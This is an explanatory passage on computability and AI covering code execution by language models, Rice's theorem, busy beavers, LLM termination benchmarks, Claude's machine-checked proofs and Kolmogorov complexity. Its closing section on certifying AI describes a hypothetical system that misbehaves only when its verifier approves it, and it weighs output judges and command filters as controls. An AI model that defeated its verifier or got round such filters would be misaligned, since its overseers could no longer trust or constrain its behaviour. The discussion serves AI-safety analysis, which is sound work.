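### Matching patterns or executing

Critics argue that language models do not execute code even when their predictions are correct. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), the models behave as if they were tracking a program's state, but they rely on statistical regularities in their training code rather than an internal simulation. For example, a model might return 720 for the altered loop at the start of this section because the loop resembles a factorial.

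Tests on rewritten programs give this objection some support. Chen and colleagues compared loops with "unrolled" versions, which do the same calculation but write out each pass as separate lines. The model completed the calculation more often for the loops. The difference appeared late in the network, after a probe could already read the answer in both versions. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, in which unrolling loops reduced models' accuracy more than any other rewriting that kept the program's meaning.

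The objection is weaker against models that write out their steps. Code World Model could not have memorized the results of Rahmani's randomly nested functions, and it correctly answered every example without strings. It also updated five shuffled variables over 128 lines with few errors when the correct line was in its context. It may well have learned to do this from regularities in the training data, but each update still depends on the current values, as in an interpreter.

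A system can execute a program by matching patterns. Turing's universal machine does this when it looks up each state and symbol in a list of rules. This counts as execution because the machine applies the same rules to every program, however it is written, for as long as the program runs. By that standard, Code World Model executes simple code on numbers and lists for a while, but it does not yet execute code on strings or long programs whose lines look alike.

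## Deciding whether arbitrary programs halt or behave as intended

Anyone can find out what a program does on one input by running it, though this may be slow. It is harder to establish facts about all of its runs, or about a run that may never end. For example, a program of a few lines can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n above 2. It runs forever only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

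### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting proof from the first section to almost every question about what programs do. Some properties depend only on the results a program computes, such as whether it doubles its input. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-statement, which is easy to check.

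The proof turns any such algorithm into a halting checker. Suppose D can determine whether any program doubles its input. To find out whether some program R ever stops, write this program:

```
def q(x):
    run(R)
    return 2 * x
```

The program q doubles every number if R stops, and never returns anything if R runs forever. We could therefore use D's answer about q to determine whether R stops, which no algorithm can do for every R. The same argument works for other properties if we change the last line of q. If a program that never returns anything counts as having the property (for example, "never outputs a password"), the last line should violate the property, so that q has the property only when R runs forever.

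The theorem rules out a procedure that is always right, always gives an answer and covers every program, but a procedure can have any two of these properties.

A halting checker can avoid wrong answers by sometimes answering "unknown". For example, a simple checker can run a program for a million steps and answer "stops" if the program stops, "runs forever" if it returns to an exact earlier configuration, and "unknown" otherwise. Better tools answer "unknown" less often.

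Restricting the programming language can also guarantee that programs halt. If a language only allows loops whose number of iterations is set before they start, every program in it halts, but some computable functions, such as Ackermann's, cannot be written in it.

Finally, one can require the programmer to supply a proof along with the program. Checking that each step follows from earlier ones is mechanical and takes finitely many steps, but sometimes no proof exists. If every program that runs forever could be proved to do so in some reliable system of axioms, anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program while going through all possible proofs in order of length, until either the program stopped or a proof that it never stops was found. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, every reliable system must leave some programs that run forever without a proof that they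 do.

The Church–Turing thesis implies that people who follow a method face the same limit. The thesis doesn't cover insight, but nobody has shown that insight can settle every case. Mathematicians also leave some questions unanswered, sometimes for centuries.

### Busy beavers

It can be hard to determine whether even a very small program halts. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run on a blank tape if it eventually stops. The longest such run is now called the nth busy beaver number. For one to four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

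Anyone who knew the nth busy beaver number could decide whether any n-state machine started on a blank tape halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can compute the busy beaver numbers for every n. They eventually outgrow every computable function.

The busy beaver number for five states is 47,176,870, which an online collaboration proved in 2024. A five-state machine has only ten rules, but there are 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, such machines, many of them equivalent. The collaborators had to show that each one either stops by step 47,176,870 or never stops. They wrote programs that each recognized certain kinds of endless run and answered "unknown" for everything else, then dealt with the few remaining machines individually. They checked the whole argument with Coq, a proof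 checker since renamed Rocq.

The *‘computability’ directory*, a reading list on gwern.net, links to this result and two related ones. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a Turing machine with about 8,000 states whose behavior cannot be determined from the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. In 2005 Joel Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov showed that, for one common type of Turing machine, a procedure can decide whether a machine halts for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The tape of this type ends on one side, and a random rule table nearly always moves the head off that end before the machine does anything interesting. A procedure that is right about most programs is therefore of little use if nobody would write those programs.

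### Language models and termination

Dedicated tools try to determine whether programs that people write will halt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with such tools on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software-verification competition. Half of the programs are longer than about 6,000 tokens. Many contain variables that can start with any of a range of values, and the task is to decide whether the program halts for all of them. About two-thirds of the programs halt in every case.

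This loop is a simple case, if i can start anywhere from −5 to 5:

```
while (i < 10) {
    if (i != 0) i = i + 1;
}
```

If i starts at 3, it increases to 10 and the loop ends. If it starts at −2, it increases to 0 and stays there forever. A model that answers "may run forever" must also supply a witness, a graph of program states that leads into a cycle. Here the graph would lead to i = 0 and then back to i = 0. UAutomizer, one of the competing tools, then checked whether the program could follow that path.

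The competition's scoring punishes guesses.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly answers "always stops" | +2 |
| Correctly answers "may run forever", valid witness | +1 |
| Correctly answers "may run forever", invalid witness | 0 |
| Answers "unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly answers "may run forever" | −16 |
| Wrongly answers "always stops" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "always stops" raises the expected score only if the model is more than 94% likely to be right. The researchers therefore asked each model ten times and counted any disagreement among the answers as "unknown". The table's last column is the share of correct "may run forever" answers that came with a valid witness.

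| Model | Score | "Unknown" (%) | Valid witnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8 | 40.7 |
| Code World Model | 3,129 | 22 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,895 | 23 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30 | 27.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude would have placed second and third in the competition, behind the tool PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. The weaker models scored much lower when asked once instead of ten times, with Qwen at 225 and GPT-4o at −5,145. The tools had 15 minutes on an ordinary processor for each program, and the comparison does not account for differences in computing resources.

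Weak witnesses barely affected these scores. Before the competition's weighting by category, a model that got every verdict right but produced no valid witness would get almost 80% of the available points. However, without a valid witness, a user has to trust the model's verdict. Most of the rejected witnesses were properly formatted graphs whose paths the checker did not accept as possible.

Part of the difficulty was the graph format. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues also asked for a condition on the starting values that makes the program run forever. For the loop above, that condition is i ≤ 0. Claude gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time and a valid graph 80% of the time. On 40 programs with products and squares, it gave the right condition 77% of the time.

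All the models scored lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads running at once. Renaming the variables and functions did not affect performance, which is some evidence against memorization. Both leading models date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

Sultan and colleagues point out that language models do worse than dedicated solvers on some decidable problems, such as logic puzzles, yet compete with them on termination, which is undecidable. They suggest this is because the competition's programs resemble natural code, while the puzzles are mostly generated artificially. That is plausible, because undecidability concerns the set of all programs and implies little about how hard a particular 2,328 programs are. Even a perfect score would not contradict the halting proof, because the model would still get some other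 programs wrong or be unable to settle them.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A language model's verdict on a program is only as reliable as the model, but a proof can be checked even if its author is unreliable. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The user has to trust the checker, which is a small program, but not the model.

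This approach has recently worked on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

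The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that for every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 160 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

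Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody needs to read them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

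Rice's theorem does not rule out proving properties of particular programs, because the method does not have to work for every program. When a bug made a property false, Claude could change the program until the property was true. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic published their specifications.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. They do not establish that a library gives correct results, or that it is safe when a program calls it in ways the tests do not. Most laptops and servers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what may be the first published machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library inside it. Proofs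 about compiled code do not depend on the compiler being correct.

A valid proof can also establish less than the user wants. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* quotes a theorem that a verified version of the zlib compression program returns the original data when it compresses and then decompresses anything smaller than 1 GB. Two functions that leave the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover files that another program compressed or that an attacker deliberately damaged. A fuller specification needs more theorems, which somebody has to think of.

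Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, therefore argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the zlib theorem supports their argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

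### The shortest program that fits the data

Undecidability also limits learning. Many networks can fit the same training examples, and they may give different outputs for every other input. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff formalized the preference for the simplest explanation by giving shorter programs more weight. The length of the shortest program that produces a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K. A string of a million zeros has a very small K, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a K of about a million bits.

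No program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With an added loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is above a million bits, it might be 11,000 bits long. It would then print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The underlying difficulty is the halting problem. A search can find shorter and shorter programs that print the string, but some even shorter candidates will still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually print it.

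Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects K to the size of a network's weights. The networks are transformers that run one block in a loop, with one new position added to the context after each pass, so they are Turing-complete. Every weight is a multiple of some fixed number δ, up to a maximum size. For a function f with complexity K, the theorem states that

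smallest possible sum of |w|ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂K

where the sum runs over all weights w and p is at least 1 (p = 2 gives the usual sum of squares). The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, so the sum is at least the number of nonzero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network can be written as a program that lists its nonzero weights. If there are N of them, giving the location of each takes about log₂N bits, so the program needs about N × log₂N bits. In the other direction, the program's bits are stored in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries in a large weight matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern into the context, and the rest of the network acts as a universal Turing machine that runs the program.

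For a program of a million bits, the approximation K / log₂K gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the construction in the proof needs about 375,000. Even for a trillion bits, the construction needs about twice as many as the formula gives.

The theorem matters for training because most large networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat proves that, with a weight penalty of the right strength, the network with the lowest total of error and penalty compresses the data about as well as the best short program. This may help explain why networks with small weights tend to do better on new data.

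But the result concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. The smallest weight sum is also uncomputable, because calculating it would give an approximate value of K, which the argument about the 11,000-bit program also rules out. Training can find a network that fits with a smaller weight sum than the last one, but no general method can show that this sum is the smallest possible. The networks in the theorem also use hardmax attention, which is hard to train by gradient descent.

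The theorem seems to conflict with the experiment by Lan and colleagues, in which a correct hand-built LSTM was not an optimum even with the standard penalties on large weights, but the two differ in weight precision. Musat's weights are multiples of δ, so they cannot store information in extra digits, and the only way to store it at a low penalty is in the choice of which weights are nonzero.

Musat also bounds the error rate on new data. If a network of this kind fits n examples perfectly, that rate is at most roughly N × log₂N / n plus smaller terms, where N is now the weight sum on the left side of the formula. The bound applies only to networks that halt on every input, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can check this for every network of this kind.

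### Can anyone certify an AI system?

Several researchers have used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the behavior of AI. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume there is a judge, a program that receives an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine for every AI system whether the judge would accept all its outputs. A system could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code, and misbehave only if the verifier approves it, so the verifier would be wrong whether it approved or rejected the system.

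The theorem concerns arbitrary systems, so Melo and colleagues do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat may output 1.3, but a final step that limits every output to between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid probability, however the network was trained.

Melo and colleagues extend this to a general design. The system runs the model, passes the output to the judge, and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge accepts, so every output of the combined system is acceptable by construction. This requires the model to stop, because the judge cannot evaluate an output that never arrives. They would guarantee this with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving a model that runs past its deadline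 a penalty larger than any reward it could earn, though training may not instill this incentive to stop.

Their paper also claims that once a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true if the inputs have a fixed maximum length, because a checker can try them all, but it is false in general. For any program R, we can write a program Q(n) that runs R for n steps, then returns 1 if R has halted and 0 if it has not. Q always halts, and it returns 0 for every n exactly when R runs forever. So even for programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the output is always 0.

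Language models have a fixed maximum input length, so it is decidable whether the judge would accept every reply of a given model. Checking all of the roughly 10¹⁹²⁴⁷ possible contexts from the section on outside memory is infeasible, but a proof that covers them all would make this unnecessary, just as Claude's proofs covered every input under 64 MB without running any of them.

Agents with unlimited memory have no such maximum, so Rice's theorem does apply to them as a class, but we can still prove properties of particular agents. Suppose that every command from an agent goes through a small program that refuses to delete files outside one folder. A proof that the program works and that commands can't bypass it would guarantee that the agent never deletes files outside that folder, whatever the model's size or goals.

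*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues that the halting problem limits moral machines, because a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find an answer or search indefinitely. The objection is weak because a machine can stop deliberating after a set time and act on its best answer so far, as people have to do.

The stronger objection to certification is that nobody knows how to write the judge, because "does what people want" is not easy to state precisely in the way that "does not crash" or "never deletes files outside this folder" is. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main practical difficulty with their design. A filter that checks one output at a time could also miss harm that results from a series of individually acceptable outputs. Filtering a model's outputs also proves nothing about the model itself. Large trained networks are not built from parts with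 proven properties, and proving much about their behavior would be hard even if Rice's theorem were false.
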